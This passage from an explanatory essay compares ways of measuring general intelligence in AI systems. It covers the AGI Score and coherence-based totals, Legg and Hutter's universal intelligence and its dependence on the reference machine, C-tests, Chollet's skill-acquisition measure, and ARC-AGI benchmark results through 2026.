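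These scores are from 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. The *A Definition of AGI* website still gives results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Other tests suggest that some domain scores would now be higher. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists 85% for GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules. GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18%, depending on the version.

Progress was less even on hallucination, which means stating false information as if it were true. GPT-5 got none of the 4 points for avoiding it. In April 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy the company had recorded on a test of factual knowledge, but still hallucinated more than the best models. Nobody can turn these results directly into an AGI Score, because Hendrycks and his co-authors usually treat success on one dataset as necessary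 but not sufficient for mastering a task.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

An average lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term storage, a kind of amnesia that the total would not show. The paper also compares a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits badly with its use of an average. It recommends publishing all ten domain scores along with the total.

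Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total that penalises uneven results. It uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

Mₚ = ((1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Suppose one system scores 60% in each of two domains and another scores 100% and 20%. Both have an ordinary average of 60%. The even system's geometric and harmonic means are also 60%, but the uneven system's are about 45% and 33%.

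Fourati sees no single correct value of p, so he averages over all values from −1 to 1:

Coherence score = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. Fourati used slightly earlier domain results, which gave GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58%. He concludes that the ordinary average exaggerates how general these models are.

The coherence score reveals imbalances that an average hides, but its exact value depends on how Fourati deals with zeros. He replaces each one with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although the true value is 0. Replacing its zero for storage with 1% instead raises the geometric mean of the published scores to 39% and the coherence score to about 36%. A model with 1% of human-level storage would hardly be more useful than one with none, so the score should not change this much.

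The coherence score also depends more than an average does on how the domains are divided. Merging the three memory domains raises GPT-5's ordinary average from 57% to 65%, but its geometric mean rises from 0% to 58%, because no domain then has a score of zero. Dividing domains has the opposite effect. Fourati calculates geometric means within each domain and finds that GPT-5's score for auditory processing falls from 60% to nearly 0%, because it failed the small subtests on rhythm, music and separating speech sounds. He takes this to mean that the original score was inflated. But dividing the domains finely enough could give almost any system or person a score close to zero.

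People can be intelligent despite having one very low score. A deaf person might score zero on auditory processing, which would make the geometric mean of all their scores 0%. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories of events, yet he had an above-average IQ. A tester would have good reason to report his amnesia, since it severely limited his daily life, but not to conclude from it that he had almost no general intelligence.

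Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with other tests. GPT-5's 24% is closer to its ARC-AGI-2 results than 58% is, and GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it got on a difficult set of reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence, because the percentage on any test depends on how hard its authors made the questions. The match may also have ended with GPT-5.5, which scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2. If it still had no long-term storage, its coherence score could be at most about 38%, even with full marks in the other nine domains.

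Fourati agrees that no single number can fully describe general intelligence and recommends that developers report the ordinary average as well. The separate domain scores are more useful than either total because readers can see which ability is missing and decide whether it matters for their purpose.

### What an independent list does and does not settle

The best argument for borrowing from psychology is that it limits what an interested party can do. Aguilera Briones (2026) makes this argument in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, an audit of competing definitions of AGI. He asks how well each definition would work as a public standard, for example if a law or contract depended on whether AGI had arrived, and rates it high, partial or low on five criteria. The next table shows his ratings for *A Definition of AGI*.

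| Criterion | Rating |
|---|---|
| Competent testers could agree on whether a system meets the definition | High |
| The definition requires breadth, and nobody can quietly narrow it after seeing results | High |
| It is clear whether a system must act on its own initiative | Partial |
| The standard of comparison is precise | High |
| The rule stays comparable over time | Partial |

Aguilera Briones rates *A Definition of AGI* highly for breadth because its ten domains come from an existing theory. A company whose model does badly at long-term storage can't remove that domain without announcing a change to the test. He contrasts this with definitions that require a system to outperform people on most cognitive tasks, since a company can then choose tasks that suit its model. A claim that AI has arrived because it outperforms educated adults on many tasks could pass such a definition, but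 it would fail under *A Definition of AGI* because GPT-5 fell well short in several domains.

Taking the list of abilities from human psychology helps protect against choosing tests that flatter a system, but only partly. Different versions of CHC theory have between about eight and 17 broad abilities, so a designer still has several lists to choose from. Hendrycks and his co-authors had to make choices that the theory didn't settle, and they already knew roughly what language models could do. There is no sign that they were trying to flatter any system, and the total score of 57% suggests the opposite.

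Aguilera Briones gives only a partial rating for stability over time, because the authors had to decide how to adapt human tests, how much each domain should count and how to combine the results. The authors likewise describe their weights as one of many possible arrangements. Aguilera Briones also warns that tests that are valid for people may not be valid for machines.

His high rating for agreement between testers is doubtful. *A Definition of AGI* describes tasks and gives examples, but it has no fixed set of questions. It is designed for different people to grade a system themselves, possibly with different totals. This is reasonable because graders can use the best tests available at the time, and developers cannot simply train a model on a published answer sheet. But two competent graders might disagree about whether GPT-5 deserved 2 or 3 points out of 4 for induction.

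The audit has a similar weakness, because Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave the ratings himself. He says others still need to test whether they would reach the same ratings. His separate governance questions may be more useful than the ratings. He asks who wrote each definition, who benefits from its verdict, who decides whether a system has met it, whether anyone outside can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. CHC theory was developed independently, but the same group adapted the tests, set the weights and published the first results for the AGI Score.

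### Comparing machines with people

The AGI Score also lacks a human comparison group. A score of 100% is supposed to mean that a system matches a well-educated adult, but "A Definition of AGI" says it represents someone highly proficient in every domain, which takes more than a degree. The paper's examples include the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and few adults know both. Without results from people, nobody can tell whether a typical graduate would score 95% or 70%, so GPT-5's 57% is hard to interpret.

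Burnell and colleagues want testers to give the same tasks to people and machines. They recommend a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Everyone should get the same instructions, answer format and tools. Testers would keep the questions private to stop developers from training on them, and independent auditors would check both the tasks and the results.

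They would then report a cognitive profile, which shows the percentage of people a system outperforms in each of the ten faculties. With a profile, testers don't have to choose weights for an overall total, though they still need weights to combine several tasks into one score for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues also want every profile to show how uncertain its scores are, since the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task. The profiles in their paper are for hypothetical systems.

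They describe a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the people in the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but it is not the same half each time. If people's scores follow a bell curve and every two faculties correlate 0.5, the share of people who are above the median in all n faculties is

1/(n + 1).

With ten faculties, about one person in 11 is above the median in all ten, and the same share is below the median in all ten. A system at exactly the median in every faculty would therefore outperform only about 9% of people in all ten, and the other 91% would beat it in at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be less than one in 1,000. Few people are at least average at everything, and a designer has to decide whether human-level AI should be required to be.

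Percentiles, like IQ norms, are of little use for a system that outperforms everyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues discuss profiles in which a system reaches the 99th percentile in every faculty, and say that such a result would need further checks because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

Tools also make it harder to tell which ability a test measures. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any tools its developer has built in, since people use it in that form. But if a system can search the internet during a history test, its score will partly measure search rather than memory. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fair, but doesn't turn the test into one of memory.

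### The contest for missing tests

Good tests already exist for some of the ten faculties, but in March 2026 Burnell and colleagues identified large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. To help fill them, DeepMind held a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and gave entrants a month to design new tests. The prizes totaled $200,000, with four grand prizes of $25,000 and two prizes of $10,000 for each of the five faculties.

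The organisers announced the results on 1 June, according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece from nocode.tech. One grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. Users of the programmers' forum Hacker News complained that an AI system had obviously written another winning entry. The article contains little evidence beyond these complaints, and a test could be good even if a machine wrote its description.

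*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of the winners, gives a more informative account. The team's entry, Turn Bench, tests executive functions with simple games. In one set, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm to produce them. The goal changes partway through, so the player may need a new plan. In one game, a Claude Haiku model identified that it should have gathered gold instead of building a farm it could no longer finish in time, but then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

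The other games are battles in which the player has to find out which creatures are strong against which opponents. All five people who tried these battles found them trivial, while some leading models struggled. This suggests the games reveal a real weakness, but five testers are far from the large, representative sample that Burnell and colleagues asked for. The winner also doubts that the results would predict how well a model does useful work, or stay the same if someone reworded the instructions.

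*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry for executive functions, which used shift scheduling. Farming games and shift scheduling both require planning, but a model could easily do well at one and badly at the other. Testers can't determine from a list that includes "executive functions" which of these tasks to use, or how many others a fair sample would need.

In November 2026, DeepMind launched another benchmark on Kaggle, which *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) presents as a test of reliability. Its 544 prompts test whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a three-week contest also offers $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still get wrong. Reliability is not one of the ten faculties in the March list, where variation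 between repeated answers appears only as a source of uncertainty in the scores.

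## Testing on all computable tasks, weighted by simplicity

A designer who borrows a list of abilities from psychology still has to decide which list to use, how to divide it and how much each entry counts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) objected in *Universal Intelligence* that Psychometric AI, once it goes beyond standard tests, again raises the question of what to test for. They tried to avoid these decisions with a formula that includes every task a computer could set and weights each one by its simplicity.

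### How the measure works

The formula is a mathematical version of an informal definition of intelligence as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent is the system under test, such as a person or a program. The environment is whatever the agent has to deal with, such as a game, a puzzle or a simulated world. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, so a tester can set any task by choosing what earns a reward.

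In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so nobody can give them all the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose weights that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler.

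To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. If K(μ) is the complexity of an environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect there, the agent's universal intelligence is

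Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

summed over all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1 and needs no norm sample. Universal psychometrics uses the same kind of weighted sum, but there the tester has to supply the tasks and weights.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails almost everywhere else. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher, since many environments contain some pattern it can exploit. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, would get the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action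 with the highest expected reward.

### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Sorting a list might take one instruction in one language and twenty in another. To calculate K, a tester must therefore choose a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Any universal computer can run any computation, but some computations need longer programs on one machine than on another.

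Suppose two agents, X and Y, earn these rewards in two environments, whose shortest programs have different lengths on two machines.

| | Reward for X | Reward for Y | Length on machine 1 | Length on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Environment B | 0.20 | 0.95 | 3 bits | 1 bit |

A 1-bit program has a weight of 1/2, and a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8. On machine 1, these two environments contribute 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.125 × 0.20 = 0.475 to X's score and 0.319 to Y's. On machine 2, they contribute 0.213 to X's score and 0.525 to Y's, so Y now leads even though neither agent has changed.

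Legg and Hutter knew about this dependence and point to a theorem that limits it. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any shortest program, equal to the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. But adding two bits still changes a weight by a factor of four, as in the example, and adding 20 bits changes it by a factor of about a million.

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, showed in 2009 how badly this can go. Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, takes an ordinary machine and any environment that a tester might want to favour, and builds a new machine from them. The new machine runs the favoured environment when it receives the one-bit program "1". It runs any ordinary program only if, say, eleven zeros come first, and it never finishes on anything else. The favoured environment now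 has a weight of 1/2, while all the others together weigh less than 0.001. In general, for any small number ε, some machine gives every agent a score in the range

½V(π, μ) ≤ Υ(π) < ½V(π, μ) + ε,

where μ is the favoured environment. If μ were chess against a fixed opponent, Deep Blue could score nearly 0.5, close to the maximum. An agent that mastered everything except chess, and earned nothing there, would score less than 0.001.

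No single environment can be a good test of intelligence. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves this for environments without randomness. For any agent in such an environment, there is another that earns the same reward by replaying a memorised list of actions and ignoring everything it observes.

Hutter himself later co-published even more damaging results in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The paper takes an AIXI built for one machine and describes an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. A second machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight. Measured on that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable policy, even doing nothing,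 can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine, and they call the measure "entirely subjective".

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains of the AGI Score, so it scores at least as high overall whatever the weights. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent beats another in this way across all computable environments. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment gives one of them full reward from then on and the other none. Together with Hibbard's construction, this means that for any two agents that ever act differently, a tester can put either one first by choosing the right machine.

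### Simple machines and strong agents

These machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter's first defence was to rule them out by accepting only simple machines, such as those with few internal states and symbols. That would exclude a machine with chess built in, but it doesn't identify a single machine, and simplicity can be measured in different ways. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find a natural choice by asking how easily each universal machine can simulate the others. His method needed a stable set of probabilities over machines, and none exists.

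Another possibility is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. Leike and Hutter reply that this just moves the problem to choosing the standard machine. The rule may also fail to exclude bad machines. Hibbard's machine can imitate the ordinary one with only eleven extra bits, and the ordinary machine can imitate Hibbard's with little more than a description of the favoured environment. If that environment is a simple coin game, both programs are short.

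Even machines that don't seem contrived weight tasks differently. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) observe that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules. They expect simple machines generally to emphasise small mathematical and logical problems, like the puzzles in some IQ tests. A designer trying to avoid the preferences of human test makers could therefore end up with questions similar to theirs.

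Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that the test would resemble the real world. Hibbard recommends an ordinary numerical programming language for much the same reason. Both proposals are sensible, but a designer who adopts either one gives up trying to avoid choosing tasks, and favours those that resemble the world in which people want machines to work.

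Legg and Hutter's other defence was that switching between simple machines should make little difference to highly intelligent agents. This is plausible for an agent that quickly learns whatever patterns it meets, but a high score under the formula doesn't guarantee a high score on another machine. AIXI has the highest possible score on its own machine and can still get nearly the lowest on another.

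The problem arises because an agent has to act. A program that only predicts a sequence sees the right answer after every guess, so a poor choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. An agent doesn't find out what reward an action would have brought unless it tries it. Leike and Hutter show that a suitably chosen machine can make AIXI expect so little reward from leaving a given policy that it follows that policy indefinitely, unless the policy's own expected reward falls close to zero.

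Legg and Veness strengthen the defence by letting agents train on sample environments before the test. An agent could then learn which first action leads to disaster. They expect AIXI to score highly on any reference machine after this training, but concede that the choice of machine still matters for more limited agents, which include every system anyone can test.

### Why some tasks have to count more

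A tester who distrusts weighting by simplicity might prefer to give equal weight to every task in a finite set. In the next table, two programs predict the second and third digits of a sequence that starts with 0. One always predicts that the previous digit will repeat, and the other always predicts that it will change.

| Sequence | Correct predictions by "repeat" | Correct predictions by "change" |
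|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other rule would also average one correct prediction, because after every possible beginning, half the sequences continue with 0 and half with 1. The programs' averages differ only when some sequences count more than others. For example, if 0, 0, 0 counts for half the total and the others for a sixth each, "repeat" averages 1.33 correct predictions and "change" averages 0.67.

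In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general result of this kind, the No Free Lunch theorem, for programs that search for the best solution to a problem. Hibbard proves one for agents in an extended version of his paper from December 2008. He gives equal weight to all finite environments with the same number of internal states, and assumes that no environment ever returns to an earlier state. Every agent then has the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

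The assumption that states never repeat matters because an agent that could return to the same situation could repeat what had worked there. Hibbard thinks the assumption is realistic, since the second law of thermodynamics implies that the universe never exactly repeats itself. People cope by recognising similar situations, which works only because similar situations tend to turn out similarly. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must favour environments in which the past helps predict the future.

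Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem does not apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally. They are right, but then their measure can separate good agents from bad ones only because it gives some tasks more weight than others. They justify the unequal weights by Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

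Hibbard objects more specifically that Occam's razor is a reason to favour short programs as answers, whereas here the programs are the tasks an agent is tested on. Longer programs tend to make harder tasks, so perhaps they should count more. He admits that this cannot work for an infinite set of environments, because the weights have to shrink towards zero for the total to stay finite. Legg and Hutter also distinguish complexity from difficulty, since an environment with very complicated workings is easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

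Still, simple environments dominate the score. Alexander complains that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. The cut-off depends on the machine, but Hibbard shows that on any machine a finite number of environments determine all but a tiny part of the score. A few lucky actions in the simplest environments can give a weak agent a lead that a better agent cannot make up in harder ones.

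Alexander suggests replacing numerical weights with votes, where each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. With finitely many voters, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that any voting rule that meets two reasonable conditions lets one voter decide everything. With infinitely many voters, other rules meet these conditions, but each needs a free ultrafilter, which determines which groups of environments are large enough to win. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can write one down explicitly. Different ultrafilters can also rank the same two agents differently, so a tester would have to choose an ultrafilter instead of weights, and could not state that choice explicitly.

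### From a formula to a usable test

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. A tester would have to rule out every shorter program to be sure of having found the shortest. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. The tester can only keep looking for shorter programs, without knowing when to end the search.

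Legg and Veness avoid this problem by generating programs at random, one symbol at a time. Short programs come up more often, so the sampling supplies the weights, and the agent's score is simply its average reward over N sampled programs:

estimated Υ(π) = (1/N) Σ V(π, pᵢ).

They used BF, a language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random values. They discarded programs that ran too long or ignored the agent's actions. They also ran each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores about zero.

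They tested that random agent and five learning programs, mostly with 10,000 sampled environments each. The simplest learner, Freq, tracked the average reward for each action and ignored its observations. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method, also used the observations. The most advanced program was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. After 100,000 rounds per environment, the programs finished in the order the researchers expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI lost ground because it learned slowly, while the others kept their order. Trial length is therefore another choice that can affect the ranking.

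The ranking changed little when Legg and Veness altered details of the machine, such as the number of symbols available or the order in which it produced observations and rewards. This is encouraging evidence against the worst fears about reference machines. But all the variants were versions of one basic machine, BF, a limit the researchers acknowledge. Ranking six programs as the designers expected is also only a mild check of the test, because they would probably have distrusted any other result.

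The experiment also suggests that some simple environments are not trivial. Almost 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five were not very interesting. Legg and Veness found many environments incomprehensible once the programs reached 30 symbols, or roughly 100 bits. But a realistic task such as running a shop would need a far longer program, so skill at that task would hardly affect the score unless the skill also helped in simpler environments.

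An older test keeps closer to ordinary IQ questions. In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test, a set of letter series that programs on a very simple machine generate. One easy item is a, d, g, j, with the answer m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which alternates between two series and continues with g. To rate difficulty, they replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

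Kt = length in bits + log₂(number of steps).

They accepted an item only if no rule of similar length gave a different answer. For example, they would reject a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c if each letter appears once more than the one before, but d if every letter after a appears twice. Rejecting such items makes the answers less sensitive to the choice of machine. The test has two drawbacks. Finding the shortest program takes a lot of computation, with more than two trillion trials for a program of 15 symbols. The test-taker also only completes series and never has to explore.

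In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, presented a new version, C-test ONE, that uses a language model as the reference machine. The programs are now written hints. A series that starts H, H, L, B, B, C becomes easy with the hint "chemical elements", because the letters are the initials of the elements' symbols. The difficulty of an item is the lowest value, over all hints that lead the model to the right continuation, of

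−log₂ P(hint | series) + log₂(number of tokens the model uses),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the hint after seeing the series. In practice, another model proposes hints, so the result is an upper estimate.

Hernández-Orallo used the small model Qwen3-14B as the reference and kept the 51 of 151 generated items that passed all the checks. He gave them to twelve models, some much stronger than Qwen3-14B, and found a correlation of −0.79 between an item's difficulty and how often the models solved it. The correlation was still −0.78 when he left the number of tokens out of the difficulty measure, so almost all the predictive power came from the hints. This is good evidence that a weak model can help rate questions for stronger ones, at least for series.

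He also repeated the analysis with two other reference models, which accepted different selections of items. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model, and the fitted curves suggest that it solves half the items at a difficulty of about 160 bits. That difficulty is about 152 bits with Phi-4-reasoning and 239 with Qwen3-8B, but the figure for Qwen3-8B is an extrapolation, because the hardest item it could rate was at 190 bits. Changing the reference affected the scale more than the ranking of the twelve models, which stayed much the same, although GPT-5.6 Sol was level with two Claude models when Phi-4-reasoning was the reference. But all three references are language models that probably share a good deal of training text, and a very different machine might give different results.

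Legg and Hutter hoped that basing their measure on computation would free it from any particular culture. When the machine is a language model, culture helps determine what counts as simple, and Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that his items are in English and lean towards Western culture. A list of English monarchs is easy on this scale because a few common words identify it. A list of Ethiopian emperors would probably be harder, even though the rule behind it is just as short.

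## Testing how fast a system learns new tasks

Developers can prepare a system for any task they know about in advance, whether the task comes from a formula or from a psychologist's list. The AI researcher François Chollet concluded in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that testers should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead of measuring skill itself.

### How developers can buy skill

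Chollet describes two ways a system can become skilled without being intelligent. One is for the programmer to build in knowledge of the task, as Evans did when he wrote ANALOGY. The intelligence is then the programmer's, and Chollet considers the finished program no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof.

The other way is to add training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores past situations with good responses, and looks up the most similar one for each new situation. It barely generalises, but with enough stored situations it could play any video game well, because developers can generate unlimited examples from a game.

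His main real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chess had misled researchers in a similar way. Newell wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning. People do use these abilities to play chess, but Deep Blue won without most of them, and its methods were useful only for similar board games.

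These examples show that skill at a familiar task is poor evidence of intelligence. But a heavily trained system could still be intelligent, since it might also learn new tasks quickly. A tester has to give it new tasks to find out.

### How the definition works

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. His formula has four main parts.

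| Part | Meaning | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The tasks that count, and how much each one matters | Determines what the tester averages |
| Priors (P) | How much of a task's solution the system starts with | More priors lower the score |
| Experience (E) | How much relevant new information the system receives while learning | More experience lowers the score |
| Generalisation difficulty (G) | How much of the solution is missing from both the system's starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples | More difficulty raises the score |

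He measures P, E and G by the lengths of computer programs, as a proportion of the shortest program that solves the task. For a system that always reaches the required skill after the same course of practice, the formula becomes

Intelligence = average over the scope of [ω × θ × G / (P + E)],

where θ is the required skill and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. The full version also allows for different courses of practice and for systems that succeed only some of the time.

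Suppose two systems both reach the required skill at a task with G = 0.6, and both start with P = 0.2. One needs little practice (E = 0.2) and the other needs much more (E = 0.8). If ω and θ are both 1, the fast learner scores 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the slow one scores 0.6/1.0 = 0.6. A system with the whole solution built in scores 0, because its G is 0.

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar part of Chollet's measure. In his example, a system learns to label points on a line. The point −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, so the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. But the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get this right. The measure therefore rewards systems that prepare for situations the simplest rule doesn't cover.

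Nobody can calculate the formula exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's measure, it uses Kolmogorov complexity. It also depends on a reference machine. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper, expresses doubt that anyone can measure generalisation at all. Chollet would probably reply that the formula is mainly a guide for designing tests. He says other definitions may be equally valid.

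### Why the tester still chooses the scope

A tester can't use the formula until someone has chosen the tasks and assigned each a value. Chollet acknowledges that this choice is subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give high value to tasks that matter to people and none to tasks outside human experience.

Chollet defends this choice by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to do well at swimming and sit-ups, so a statistician could extract a general factor of fitness. But even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human minds are specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. He concludes that a universal scale of intelligence makes no sense and that testers need a human frame of reference.

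This is more candid than trying to avoid the choice, but the tester still has to choose which tasks to include. A robot that learned quickly from LiDAR data but slowly from pictures could rank first or last depending on that choice.

Chollet narrows the scope with core knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology about the assumptions people are born with. The theory has four parts:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist and affect one another by contact.
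- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has basic geometry, such as distance, direction, and inside and outside.

If a test requires only these assumptions, nobody should gain much from knowing history or English, and people and machines can start on roughly equal terms.

### One puzzle

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles based on this list. Each puzzle usually has about three pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

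In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. The table shows a simplified version with a single row of cells, where R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty cell.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R R · · · B | · · · R R B |
| Example 2 | B · · R · · | B R · · · · |
| Test | · B · · · R | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be to move red three cells to the right. But in the second example red moves two cells to the left, which rules this out. Moving red until it touches blue fits both examples and gives the answer · B R · · ·. Most people find this easy because they see the two red cells as one object and expect objects to stop when they meet. Without those assumptions, a test-taker would have many more rules to consider.

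The real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and test-takers have three attempts to choose the size of the answer grid and get every cell right. Chollet wanted every puzzle to be different, and he wrote most of them by hand because he thought developers could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. He also kept 200 puzzles private.

A system's score is the percentage of puzzles it solves. The formula divides by priors and experience, but the tester measures neither. The test limits the examples for each puzzle and relies on novelty to make earlier training less useful, so it measures skill under conditions that should make skill hard to gain through extensive training.

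### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two more versions. It describes all three in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Grid puzzles | Grid puzzles that need more steps of reasoning | Games without instructions |
| Who solved the tasks | At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle | People without training solved every puzzle | At least two of ten people completed each game |
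| Typical time for people | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Early best score | About 20% (2020 contest) | 24% (2025 contest) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Best score by November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the setup |

The recent scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, except for the 81.2%, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The early contest scores are not directly comparable with them, because contestants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. But the winning contest score on ARC-AGI-2 also rose sharply, from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

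The foundation believes that models did well on the first two versions partly because developers had trained them on similar puzzles, perhaps unintentionally. A developer can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, check its solutions and train it on the correct ones. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only digits, but the model's reasoning referred to green and magenta, which were the correct ARC colours for those digits. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they raised the score.

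ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 110 are private and deliberately different from the public ones. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, then presses a key or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked at whether a single program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar.

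A player's score for a level depends on the number of actions. If a is the player's count and h is the human baseline, then

level score = (h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it excludes those who failed. Half of the people who completed it needed at least that many actions. An average member of the public would therefore score less than 100%, even though the foundation says that humans can solve every game.

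Progress was much faster than on the earlier versions. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% in its better setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Once a model worked out how a game functioned, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

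### Whether all three versions measure the same thing

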